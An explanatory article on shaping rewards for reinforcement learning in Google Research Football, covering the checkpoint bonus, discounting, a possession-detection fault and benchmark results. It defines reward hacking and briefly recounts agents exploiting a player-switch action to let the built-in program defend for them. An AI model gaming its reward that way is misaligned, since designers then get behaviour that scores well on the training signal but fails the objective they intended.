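# Checkpoint and possession rewards in reinforcement learning for football, and how they can distort the objective

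## Learning football from goals alone, and why it is slow

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In football the obvious reward is a point for each goal, but an untrained agent can play for a very long time before it scores. Designers therefore often add small bonuses for things that tend to come before goals, such as holding the ball or carrying it forward. The best-known example is the checkpoint reward in Google Research Football, a simulator that Google released in 2019. These bonuses can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also produce an agent that is better at collecting bonuses than at winning.

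### States, actions and returns

In a football match, the agent makes a long series of small decisions. The state of the match at each step consists of where the ball and the 22 players are, who has possession, what the score is, and how tired everyone is. The agent then picks an action, such as a short pass or a run towards the corner flag. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. For example, when the agent is alone in front of the goalkeeper, the policy might shoot with probability 0.8 and keep dribbling with probability 0.2. Training adjusts those probabilities. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, either a full match or a short practice scenario such as a counter-attack.

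The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average.

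Small changes in the discount factor γ matter in football because the time steps are so short. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues tried four values between 0.99 and 0.999 in *Google Research Football* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, and chose different ones for different training algorithms. At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.993 makes a goal ten seconds away worth about half as much as a goal now, and a goal a minute away about 1.5% as much. With a γ of 0.999, the goal a minute away keeps 55% of its value.

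### The simulator

Google Research Football is a three-dimensional, physics-based game with most of the real rules, including offsides, corners, fouls and cards. A match between two teams of eleven lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. The agent chooses among 19 actions. Eight are running directions and four are kicks (short pass, long pass, high pass and shot). The rest are sliding tackles, dribbling, sprinting, commands to stop running, sprinting or dribbling, and doing nothing. In the usual set-up, the agent controls one player at a time. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), this is the ball carrier in attack and the player nearest the ball in defence. A simple built-in program moves the teammates.

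The opponent is also a hand-written program, a "bot" that follows fixed rules and has three suggested difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard). According to Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, the difficulty setting mainly changes how fast the bot reacts and leaves its strategy unchanged. The simulator is also random by default, so the same shot from the same spot can have different results. Besides full matches, it has eleven practice scenarios, most of which end after 400 steps, or earlier if a team scores or the attackers lose the ball.

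The simulator's basic reward, called SCORING, is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. Researchers call this reward sparse because it is zero at every other step. Goals are also rare in real football, with an average of two to three a match according to *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025). Three goals in a simulated match would mean that one step in a thousand had a nonzero reward. Researchers still use the goal-only reward as a deliberately hard test, for example in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

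### Why goals are a slow teacher

Early in training, an agent's policy is close to random and almost never scores. Kurach and colleagues point out that a goal may need "a long sequence of consecutive events", because the attackers have to get through a defence and then beat a goalkeeper.

As an illustration, suppose that scoring a goal takes ten successful actions in a row (win the ball, turn, find a teammate, and so on), and that a beginner has an independent 0.3 probability of succeeding at each. An attack then ends in a goal with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 169,000. If the team starts an attack every ten seconds, it has 30 attempts per match and will score about once in 5,600 matches, or 17 million steps of play.

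The same arithmetic shows why early progress is so hard to detect. If the agent becomes twice as good at the first link of the chain, succeeding with probability 0.6, the chance of a goal only rises to about 1 in 85,000, and its rewards will not noticeably change over any reasonable number of matches. If it became twice as good at all ten links, the chance would rise to about 1 in 165. Nearly all of the visible increase in reward therefore comes late, after a long period in which the agent improves with no visible effect.

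Results from the practice scenarios show that agents can learn from goals alone when goals are easy to reach. When a player starts with the ball and faces an empty goal, Kurach and colleagues found that the goal-only reward was enough for both algorithms they tried, within one million steps. Most of the other scenarios, which add a goalkeeper and defenders, took between 5 and 50 million steps. Because the harder scenarios also have more opposition, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer chain of actions before a goal.

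In full matches, PPO, a widely used training algorithm, trained with the goal-only reward for 50 million steps, the equivalent of 58 days of uninterrupted football. Against the easy bot it ended with an average goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) of 0.09 per match, roughly a draw. Against the hard bot it lost by an average of 1.39 goals. IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from hundreds of copies of the game at once, was no better after 20 million steps. After 500 million it beat the easy bot by about five goals but still lost narrowly to the medium and hard ones. Ape-X DQN, which learns to estimate how much return each action will bring, did best of the three. After 500 million steps it beat the easy bot by about eight goals and the medium bot by two, and was about level with the hard one. So at least some algorithms can learn from goals alone, but they need an enormous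 amount of play to do it.

Even when a goal does come, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Pignatelli and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and describe it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from limited experience. In an attack that lasts thirty seconds, the agent makes 300 choices and receives a single +1. The simplest learning rules make all 300 choices more likely in future, giving more weight to the later ones. At a discount factor of 0.993, an action ten seconds before the goal gets about half as much credit as the shot itself, whether it was the pass that split the defence or a pointless step sideways.

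Averaging over many goals removes the credit given to pointless steps, because they turn up about as often in failed attacks as in successful ones. But goals are rare, so this takes a long time. Football also has other difficulties that the survey lists. Most single actions barely change the result, and many different sequences of actions lead to the same position, so it is unclear which sequence worked. Luck makes learning harder still, because a poor shot that happens to go in earns as much reward as a good one.

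A beginner that never scores still concedes, so the −1 for conceding gives it some feedback, nearly all of it about defending. In principle, this could teach a team to play too safely, because keeping the ball is a decent way to avoid conceding, and a team that has hardly ever scored has little reason to risk losing the ball.

### Adding a bonus

A shaping reward, or bonus, is an extra reward that designers add to the task's own reward to speed up learning. The training reward at each step is then the goal-only reward plus the bonus, and the shaped return is the sum of these training rewards over an episode, discounted as before. Designers use the bonus to build in knowledge of the game that the agent would otherwise have to discover. The checkpoint reward, for example, builds in the knowledge that moving up the pitch helps a team to score. It adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball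 in each of ten zones successively closer to the opponent's goal.

In the invented example, a bonus for completing the third link of the chain would arrive once in 37 attacks instead of once in 169,000. It would also arrive within seconds of the actions that earned it, so far fewer actions would be candidates for the credit. Few people dispute this practical case for shaping. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a paper mostly about how rewards go wrong, also notes that an agent often needs frequent rewards to find a rare objective within a practical training budget.

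Football research has used bonus rewards from the start. In *Introducing Google Research Football*, Google's announcement of the simulator, Kurach and Bachem (2019) compared agents rewarded only for goals with agents also rewarded for moving the ball closer to goal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) names TiZero as the first system whose makers claimed to have mastered the full eleven-a-side game from scratch. TiZero trained for 45 days on a large amount of computing power but still needed shaping rewards, a hand-made sequence of easier tasks and several other aids. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still rewards its agents for both goals and checkpoints.

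### Objective, training reward and evaluation measure

Once there is a bonus, three things that are easy to run together have to stay apart.

The intended objective is what the designers want, which in football is presumably to win matches. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step. The evaluation measure is the statistic people use to judge the finished agent. Kurach and colleagues used average goal difference, even for agents trained with the checkpoint reward, so the bonuses did not count in the final comparison. Song and colleagues prefer the win rate because winning is normally the point of a match. The two measures can give conflicting results, since a team that wins three matches 1–0 and loses a fourth 0–5 has a win rate of 75% but an average goal difference of −0.5.

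Even the goal-only reward is a slightly imperfect stand-in for winning. Without discounting, its sum over a match is exactly the goal difference, so it treats every goal alike. Suppose a team leads 1–0 with seconds left and can either hold the ball safely or launch an attack that is equally likely to bring a second goal or an equaliser. The expected reward from that point is zero either way, but holding the ball secures the win. This mismatch is small, and most researchers reasonably ignore it. A bonus can create a much larger one because it rewards things other than goals. An agent's shaped return, which includes the bonus, can then climb during training while its match results stay flat or get worse, and the training curve alone won't reveal the problem. For this reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, insists on logging real task metrics separately from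 the training reward.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a training reward as misspecified if it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective gives. Reward hacking is behaviour by a trained agent that scores well on the training reward while doing worse on the intended objective. Misspecification is a property of the reward itself, so it can be harmless as long as no agent learns to exploit it.

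A loophole can also lie in the environment rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment offers a way around the task, though it describes the border as fuzzy. A mild example of the second kind appeared during the development of Google's simulator. Kurach and colleagues experimented with a twentieth action, which let the agent switch to a different player in defence. Policies tended to use it to hand players back to the built-in program, which then defended for them, so the team removed the action.

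## How the checkpoint reward works

The checkpoint reward is a bonus of up to 1 point per episode for bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal. Agents receive it in addition to +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Papers use the name differently. Kurach and colleagues use CHECKPOINT for the goal reward and the bonus together, while Song and colleagues use it for the bonus alone and call the sum the "dense" reward.

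### The rule

Kurach and colleagues divide the opponent's half into ten zones by straight-line distance from the goal, so the zones are rings around the goal rather than strips across the pitch. A player at the corner flag is in a zone further out than a player on the penalty spot, even though the corner flag is further forward.

The team earns 0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in a given zone. There are ten zones, so the maximum is 1, the same as the reward for one goal. When the team scores, it also receives any part of that 1 it has not yet collected. The bonuses do not reset at half-time, so a team that collects all ten early in a match gets no more of them.

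In pseudocode, for a single learning agent:

```
at the start of the episode:
    collected = 0

after each step:
    reward = 0
    if the team has just conceded:
        reward = −1
    if the team has just scored:
        reward = 1 + 0.1 × (10 − collected)
        collected = 10
    otherwise, if the team has the ball:
        reached = number of zones from the outermost
                  one up to the ball's position
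        if reached > collected:
            reward = reward + 0.1 × (reached − collected)
            collected = reached
```

The last four lines cover a case that the verbal rule leaves unclear. In practice, a team that first gets the ball deep in the opponent's half also receives the bonuses for the outer zones it skipped, although a literal reading of the rule would give it only 0.1. In *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, a question on the simulator's user forum, Januszewski (2020) described a practice scenario in which the player starts with the ball close to an empty goal and often received 0.9 in a single step.

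### Why the rule has so many conditions

The once-per-episode limit stops an agent from repeatedly collecting the 0.1 bonus for moving into a closer zone by stepping back and forth over the same line. Without the limit, an agent that re-entered the zone every two seconds would collect 150 bonuses in five minutes, as much reward as 15 goals.

The team must also have possession when the ball reaches the zone. A kick upfield that the defence collects earns no reward, even if it moves the ball as far as a completed pass.

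Kurach and colleagues added the bonus for uncollected zones so that agents would not lose reward by scoring from a distance. Without this bonus, in a practice scenario that ends when the team scores, a goal from the sixth zone would earn 0.6 for the zones plus 1 for the goal, for a total of 1.6, while moving the ball through all ten zones before scoring would earn 2.0. Agents would then have a reason to turn down good shots. With the bonus, both goals earn 2.0.

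None of these conditions takes a bonus away. A team that carries the ball into the tenth zone and immediately loses it keeps every bonus it has earned, and it gets no penalty when the opponent advances.

Designers can choose the number of zones. *GridToPix* (2021), a study of training agents with minimal supervision, used only three, between the central attacker's starting position and the goal, in a scenario where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Each zone gave a bonus of 0.1, for a maximum of 0.3, so a goal was worth more than three times as much as all the bonuses together, whereas in the original version the two are equal.

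### What different results are worth

Without discounting, the shaped return of a full match has a simple form:

shaped return = goal difference + bonus total

The bonus total is 1 if the team has scored at least once, because it receives the bonuses for all uncollected zones with its first goal. Otherwise, the total is 0.1 times the number of zones collected.

| Result (own team first) | Zones reached | Goal difference | Bonus total | Shaped return |
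|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0–0 | all ten | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1–0 | any | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 0–1 | none | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0–1 | all ten | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1–1 | any | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2–1 | any | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 1–2 | any | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Some of the ties in the last column are harmless. Wins of 1–0 and 2–1 both total +2, but the goal-only reward also treats them alike. The tie at 0 is a problem because a team that draws 0–0 without entering the opponent's half gets the same total as a team that loses 0–1 but reaches all ten zones, or one that loses 1–2. The goal-only reward puts the draw one point above both defeats.

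In a single match, the bonus can at worst give a narrow defeat the same shaped return as a draw. A defeat has a shaped return of at most 0, a draw between 0 and 1, and a win at least 2, so the bonus can't lift a defeat above a draw or a draw above a win.

Averaged over many matches, the shaped return can be higher for a team with a worse goal difference. Suppose one team never leaves its own half and draws every match 0–0, so its average shaped return is 0. Another team reaches all ten zones in every match, but loses nine matches out of ten by 0–1 and draws the other 0–0. Its average shaped return is 0.1, even though its average goal difference is −0.9. Whether the bonus also changes which policy is best overall is a separate question.

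Average rewards in practice scenarios can be just as hard to interpret. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a scenario in which one attacker runs at goal. The episode ends when a team scores, when the attacker loses the ball, or after 200 steps. An attack that scores always gets the maximum total reward of 2.0, and one that fails gets at most 1.0. An average of 1.0 could therefore come from an agent that scores in half its attacks and loses the ball straight away in the others, or from one that always reaches the tenth zone and never scores.

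Users of the simulator ran into this ambiguity early on. In another forum question, *Goal output when training with reward shaping wrappers*, Zhou (2020) asked whether the reward in the training logs included the checkpoint bonuses, and how to record a figure based only on goals.

### What discounting changes

The table above leaves out discounting. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sets the discount factor γ to 0.993 for football, so a reward 100 steps (ten seconds) away counts for about half its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about a thousandth (0.993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009).

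An attack might start on the halfway line, enter a new zone every second, and end in a goal one second after the tenth zone. Without discounting, the bonuses total 1 and the goal is also worth 1. Discounted back to the start of the attack, the bonuses are worth 0.69 and the goal 0.46. The bonuses therefore make up 60% of the attack's discounted reward, because they come sooner.

The reward for uncollected zones still removes the incentive to delay a shot when returns are discounted. Suppose the same team shoots from the fifth zone and scores after six seconds, ending the episode. The discounted return is about 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the slower goal. Without the reward for uncollected zones, the early goal would return only about 1.1, and the agent would do better to keep dribbling.

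Over a whole match, discounting can give a losing team a much higher shaped return than a winning one. Suppose a team collects all ten zones in the first ten seconds and concedes the only goal at step 1,000. Its return from kick-off is about 0.69, because the late goal is discounted to almost nothing. A second team stays in its own half for almost a minute and a half, then makes the same kind of attack and scores the only goal at step 1,000. Its return from kick-off is about 0.002.

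Discounting distorts the goal-only reward in a similar way, because a goal scored early can outweigh two conceded late. The checkpoint reward makes this worse, because bonuses are much easier to collect than goals in the opening seconds. A higher discount factor, such as 0.999, reduces the effect.

These figures are calculated from kick-off, but an agent chooses again at every step. A goal one second away has 93% of its full weight even at γ = 0.993. The distortion matters most when the agent has to choose between an immediate reward and a much later one, for example when it can either rush forward or build an attack patiently.

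### What the agent can't see

The reward for having the ball in the sixth zone is 0.1 on the first visit and zero on every later one, even if the players and the ball are in exactly the same places. The checkpoint reward therefore depends on the history of the episode as well as the current position, and the agent may have no record of that history.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what happens next. In *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis that used the simulator, Schraner (2022) points out that a single image of a match lacks this property, because two identical images can come from moments when the ball is travelling in opposite directions. Schraner therefore gave the agent the last four images together.

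Four images are enough to show which way the ball is moving, but at ten steps a second they cover less than half a second of play, so they can't show whether the team visited the sixth zone a minute ago. Schraner describes the simulator's other two formats as a small map marking the players and the ball, and a list of 115 numbers covering positions, possession and the state of the game. Neither description includes a count of collected zones. The full-screen image does show the scoreboard, which is a partial clue because a team that has scored has no bonuses left to collect.

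Because the count is missing from the picture, the reward looks random to the agent. If the sixth-zone bonus is still available half the times the agent gets there, its best estimate of the bonus from the picture alone is 0.05. That is too low on first visits and too high on later ones, which adds noise to learning.

The problem should be small in short practice scenarios, where the agent starts from a familiar position and usually moves forward, so its location is a good indication of which zones it has collected. In a full match, a team may visit the same zone dozens of times, and only the first visit counts. One remedy would be to add the number of collected zones (0 to 10 in the single-agent pseudocode above) to the observation. Another would be to use a network with memory, such as the LSTM that Schraner lists as an option for tracking the ball's movement. Such a network could in principle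 learn to keep count.

### Sharing the bonus within a team

In the original experiments, a single agent controlled one player at a time, so that agent received every reward. Song and colleagues study teams in which every player except the goalkeeper is a separate learning agent, so the designer has to choose whether a bonus goes only to the player with the ball or to every agent on the team.

As Zhou understood it, the default gives every agent the full team reward, which is 0.1 when the team advances by one zone and 1 when it scores. Sharing suits a team game because an agent that earned bonuses only for its own time on the ball would have a reason not to pass. But it also makes credit assignment harder. A defender jogging near the halfway line gets the same 0.1 as the winger who just beat two opponents, and has to learn over many episodes that the jogging made no difference.

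Software built on top of the simulator can also change the balance between goal and checkpoint rewards. The football code in xuance, a library for training agents, adds up all the agents' goal rewards and gives each agent the total, then applies the simulator's optional reward settings, including the checkpoint bonus. If three agents each start with +1 for a goal, each ends up with 3, while reaching a new zone still earns 0.1. A goal is then worth 30 times as much as a single checkpoint, instead of the 10 times that Kurach and colleagues intended. Two papers that both report using the checkpoint reward may therefore have trained their agents on different rewards.

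### A fault in detecting possession

The forum question that revealed the 0.9 rewards also uncovered a fault. In February 2020 Januszewski let an agent act at random for 32 episodes of the empty-goal scenario and counted the rewards. Of 2,510 steps, 2,474 gave no reward, 21 gave 0.9, and ten gave 0.1 or 0.2. The other five steps were goals, one giving 1.1 and four giving 2.0. Checkpoint bonuses made up 83% of the total reward, so an agent starting to learn here would learn mostly from the checkpoints.

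The player starts this scenario with the ball, already past most of the checkpoints. Januszewski therefore expected a large bonus after the first step, whatever the agent did. But one running direction reliably earned 0.9, three others did so only occasionally, and every other action earned nothing. The four rewards of 2.0 also look odd, because they mean the player scored without having collected any checkpoints beforehand.

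Anton Raichuk, one of the simulator's developers, first replied that the program was wrongly detecting which team had the ball at the start of the episode. A day later, Raichuk found the reason. The simulator reports the state of the game every tenth of a second, and the player was passing the ball backwards between two reports. The player did not have the ball in either report, so the reward code registered no possession and withheld the bonus.

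The team can still collect a withheld bonus by winning the ball back in the same area, and a goal awards all outstanding bonuses. The delay would hardly matter in a full match, but it matters more in a short scenario, which may end before the team gets another chance. The fault also gives the agent slightly misleading feedback, since two opening moves from the same position can earn very different rewards for reasons unrelated to their quality.

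Raichuk saw no easy fix that would keep new results comparable with old ones. The developers would have had to release a new version of the simulator, rerun all their experiments and update their paper. The fault affected only the checkpoint reward, which Raichuk described as "a custom reward that we came up with to simplify the learning", so the developers were inclined to leave it alone. That was sensible for comparing agents trained on the same version, since they all have the same fault. But researchers who write their own checkpoint reward from the published description may not reproduce the fault, and their agents would then train on a slightly different reward.

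## What the checkpoint reward did to training results

Kurach and colleagues measured the effect of the checkpoint reward when they introduced the simulator in 2019. They trained three algorithms with and without the bonus against the easy, medium and hard bots, and compared average goal differences. With the bonus, several agents that had drawn or lost became clear winners. Others hardly changed, and a few did worse.

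### The original benchmark

PPO limits how far each update can move its policy. It ran on one machine with 16 copies of the game. IMPALA collected play from 500 copies and corrected for some of it coming from slightly outdated versions of the policy. Ape-X DQN used 150 copies and stored past play so that it could learn from the same goal many times.

For each combination of algorithm, reward and bot, the team trained five agents from different random starting points, known as seeds. The table gives the average goal difference per match, first with the goal-only reward and then with the checkpoint reward.

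| Algorithm and training steps | Easy bot | Medium bot | Hard bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million | 0.05 → 6.23 | −0.74 → 0.38 | −1.32 → −1.25 |
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 → −1.00 | −0.89 → −1.86 | −1.38 → −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 20 million | −1.17 → −1.15 | −1.63 → −2.04 | −2.12 → −2.22 |
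| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

The checkpoint reward produced its largest gain with PPO against the easy bot, where the result after 50 million training steps improved from a draw to a win by almost nine goals. With IMPALA against the hard bot, the result after 500 million steps improved from a loss by about half a goal to a win by three.

Six of the 18 results were worse with the bonus. After 500 million steps, DQN beat the easy bot by 7.06 goals with the bonus, compared with 8.16 without it. IMPALA was about a goal worse with the bonus at every difficulty level after 20 million steps.

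IMPALA's early deficit didn't last. In a separate experiment on ways of presenting the game to the agent, Kurach and colleagues trained IMPALA with the checkpoint reward against the easy bot. Its average goal difference after 100 million steps was 7.62, higher than the 5.14 that the agents rewarded only for goals reached after 500 million.

These numbers come from 2019 algorithms given a fixed amount of training. Later systems, including TiZero, have beaten the simulator's strongest bot in full matches.

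### How much the benchmark shows

With only five agents per result, some of the gaps could be luck. DQN's goal differences against the easy bot had a standard deviation (the typical distance of one agent from the average) of about one goal with either reward. By a rough calculation, a gap as large as the 1.1 goals between the two averages would occur about one time in ten even if the reward made no difference. The evidence for DQN's improvement against the hard bot is stronger, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in sixty. The big gains for PPO and IMPALA are far too large to be luck, and so is IMPALA's early deficit.

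Kurach and colleagues write that a positive score on the hard level requires the checkpoint reward and 500 million steps. In their table, however, DQN averages 0.27 without the bonus, although the standard deviation of 0.56 makes this hard to distinguish from a draw. It would be more accurate to say that no algorithm clearly beat the hard bot without the bonus. They also describe DQN and IMPALA as beating the medium bot "only barely" with the goal-only reward, but in the table DQN wins by two goals and IMPALA loses.

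A bigger problem is that the reward wasn't the only thing that changed. Kurach and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each algorithm and reward, trying 100 combinations with three seeds each against the easy bot. PPO ended up with a learning rate nearly three times as high for the checkpoint reward as for the goal-only reward, and with a discount factor of 0.993 instead of 0.997. The gap of 8.6 goals therefore can't be attributed to the reward alone.

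Tuning the settings separately for each reward is reasonable for a practical comparison, since anyone who adopts a new reward would tune for it. Using the same settings for both would have risked favouring whichever reward they suited. But the search probably worked better with the checkpoint bonus. With its best goal-only settings, PPO did little better than draw with the easy bot after 50 million steps, so most of the 100 combinations may have scored about the same, and the choice between them may have been close to arbitrary.

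The tuning may also explain why IMPALA started badly with the checkpoint reward. The team chose IMPALA's settings based on results after 500 million steps. The entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages an agent to keep varying its actions, was about 170 times as high with the checkpoint reward as without it. An agent that experiments for longer tends to play worse at first. The bonus may instead have drawn the agents forward before they had learned to defend. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published averages, because they don't separate goals scored from goals conceded.

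DQN benefited only slightly from the checkpoint reward, possibly because it stores past play and can learn from a rare goal many times. That would fit its results when only goals were rewarded, which were better than IMPALA's against every bot after 500 million steps.

In the practice scenarios, Kurach and colleagues found only minor differences between the two rewards for PPO and IMPALA within 50 million steps. This makes sense if the bonus mainly helps by guiding agents that would otherwise almost never score. Most practice attacks start with the ball in the opponent's half, so even clumsy play sometimes produces a goal. However, the comparison is flawed because the PPO curves for the checkpoint reward come from an older version of the simulator than the other results.

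### Teams in which every player learns

Song and colleagues compared the two rewards again in 2023, this time with teams of separate learning agents. They measured the win rate in six practice scenarios, ranging from a two-player attack to a corner kick with full teams. Since these episodes end when the attackers lose the ball, a win means that the attack scored.

The comparison averages results from five algorithms that adjust the policy directly, as PPO does. Agents with the checkpoint bonus won more often in all six scenarios, and their results varied less. Song and colleagues show the size of the advantage only in charts. When they looked at each algorithm separately, the goal-only reward gave weaker and less stable results in most cases.

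Unlike the 2019 benchmark, this study lists one group of settings for each algorithm and scenario, regardless of the reward, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the checkpoint reward. The comparison could still favour that reward if the researchers found the settings while using it.

This result seems to conflict with that of Kurach and colleagues, who found minor differences in similar scenarios, but two differences in design could explain the discrepancy. Song and colleagues trained their agents for about 10 to 13 million steps in most scenarios, compared with 50 million in the 2019 study, so agents without the checkpoint reward had less time to catch up. Their agents also had to learn to move together, whereas the 2019 study trained a single agent whose teammates already ran to sensible positions.

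Song and colleagues used the checkpoint reward as standard in full matches. Their five policy-adjusting algorithms won between 95% and 99% of five-a-side matches and between 45% and 60% of eleven-a-side matches. These are the highest average win rates reached during training, so they slightly overstate the algorithms' performance. Two other algorithms, QMIX and QPLEX, which learn to predict returns as DQN does, won no matches of either size even with the checkpoint reward.

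In five-a-side matches with the goal-only reward, agents repeatedly settled on keeping the ball without moving forward or attacking. Song and colleagues suggest that the teams conceded early in training and rarely discovered how to score, which reinforced cautious play. The problem was milder in eleven-a-side matches, and they think this is because having more players made a chance goal more likely.

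The goal-only reward is closer to the real objective, but here it produced less useful behaviour than the checkpoint reward. A team that never attacks can't win, and the goal-only reward reflects that, but the agents scored too rarely to learn this. The checkpoint reward helps because it rewards agents for moving forward long before they score their first goal.

### More recent evidence

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that use the simulator tend to choose one reward and apply it to every agent. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* both reward only goals, to make their scenarios more challenging. *HiComm* (2026), a study of communication between teammates, rewards goals and checkpoints. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement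 Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) combines the goal reward with bonuses modelled on TiZero's. Using one reward throughout suits comparisons between algorithms, but it gives no new measurement of what the checkpoint bonus adds.

The nearest recent experiment in the same simulator tested a different bonus. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams for about 28 million steps of eleven-a-side football. Some teams received only the goal reward. Others also got a bonus based on expected threat, a value for each part of the pitch that the researchers calculated from the 2018 World Cup. Like the checkpoint reward, this bonus depends on where the ball is, but it also subtracts reward when the ball moves back to a less promising place.

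Against the hard bot, the expected-threat bonus did not raise win rates above the level where goal-only training stalled, and both stopped improving at around 15 million steps. In the policies that Ma and colleagues inspected, one player dribbled towards goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner. A third group of teams did better with a bonus from a model that compares images with text. The model scored pictures of the match by how well they fitted a written description of good play. These results suggest that rewarding the ball's position isn't always enough, although training lasted only 28 million steps, which is short for full matches.

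In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a closer copy of the checkpoint rule in a different simulator, RoboCup 2D, which researchers have long used for robot football competitions. They give the team a bonus whenever it brings the ball under control in a more valuable position than any it has reached before in the episode. When the team scores, it receives any remaining bonus, as in Google's version. They trained agents with and without the bonus, using three seeds, and measured how often attacks ended in a goal.

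How much the bonus helped QMIX depended on how hard the task was. With an empty goal, QMIX scored in 95% of attacks with or without the bonus. With an opponent in the way, it scored in 61% with the bonus and 25% without. The 61% is an average over three agents, two of which scored in 96% and 86% of their attacks, while the third never scored.

All of those QMIX agents also had an action mask, a filter that removes unsuitable actions and forces a shot whenever a built-in check finds a good chance. Without the mask, QMIX never scored past the single opponent, even with the bonus. In the hardest scenario, where several attackers faced a compact defence, it scored in 49% of attacks with both the mask and the bonus, 29% with the mask alone and 1% with the bonus alone. Qin and colleagues note that their bonus depends only on position and doesn't directly represent the timing of a shot. The mask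 mattered less for other algorithms. One version of PPO scored past the single opponent in 89% of attacks with the bonus and no mask.

The best recent evidence on how long an advantage from shaping lasts comes from another game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a win-or-lose reward with a shaped one in an online strategy game, using four seeds for each. After 24 hours of training, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games against the win-or-lose agents. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, equivalent to winning about 63% of games. The final agent trained for much longer on wins and losses alone and reached superhuman play.

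The evidence on whether football follows the same pattern is mixed. After 500 million steps, DQN's results are consistent with a bonus that matters less once an algorithm can learn from goals, but IMPALA's are not, since its checkpoint agents were still 7.7 goals ahead against the easy bot.

### Why the comparison has to use goals

The football studies that trained agents both with and without a bonus all judged the finished agents by goals or wins. If they had used each agent's training reward instead, the checkpoint agents could have earned up to one extra point in every match.

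That point could have made the checkpoint agents look slightly better than the goal-only agents in some of the 2019 results where they were clearly worse. After 20 million steps against the easy bot, IMPALA's checkpoint agents had a goal difference of −1.00 and its goal-only agents −0.01. If the checkpoint agents had reached all ten zones in every match, their average training reward would have been 0.00. Against the medium bot, the same bonus would have turned a goal difference of −1.86 into a reward of −0.86, compared with −0.89 for the goal-only agents. Against the hard bot, it would have turned −2.24 into −1.24, compared with −1.38.

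Counting checkpoint bonuses in the score can't explain the largest gains. The bonuses add at most 1 to a match, so they couldn't make a draw with the easy bot look like a win by almost nine goals. The choice between reporting rewards and reporting goals matters much more in a practice scenario, where the bonuses can be worth as much as the only goal. *HiComm*, for example, reports its main football results as average team rewards in a counter-attack scenario. If those averages include the checkpoint bonuses, they don't show how often the agents scored.

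The same problem occurs outside football. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a spacecraft-landing task in which a return of 100 means success under the sparse reward. The shaped reward can give a higher return for a landing that is no better. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) scores all its agents on a separate measure of how well they defended a network. Two groups of agents both scored 0.9, but their average training rewards were 100 and 75 because their reward functions counted different things.

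Using the same measure for all agents can also reveal harmful side effects. *Tev* (2026), a study of software agents on long tasks, trains with a progress bonus that can in theory change which behaviour is best. It therefore reports only how often agents complete the whole task, and uses agents trained without the bonus as a control. The equivalents in football are goal difference and a control trained only on goals.

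A team can do better on measures of ball progress without getting better results, so these measures can't replace goals here. In full RoboCup 2D matches, Qin and colleagues recorded the score and how far each team advanced into valuable positions. QMIX advanced more than three times as far as players choosing actions at random, but it lost by 22.8 goals a match, while the random players lost by 19.5. The difference in goals may be due to chance, because there were only three seeds and the results varied widely. The result also isn't evidence that QMIX was optimizing for the bonus, which made up less than 0.03% of the total size of its rewards.

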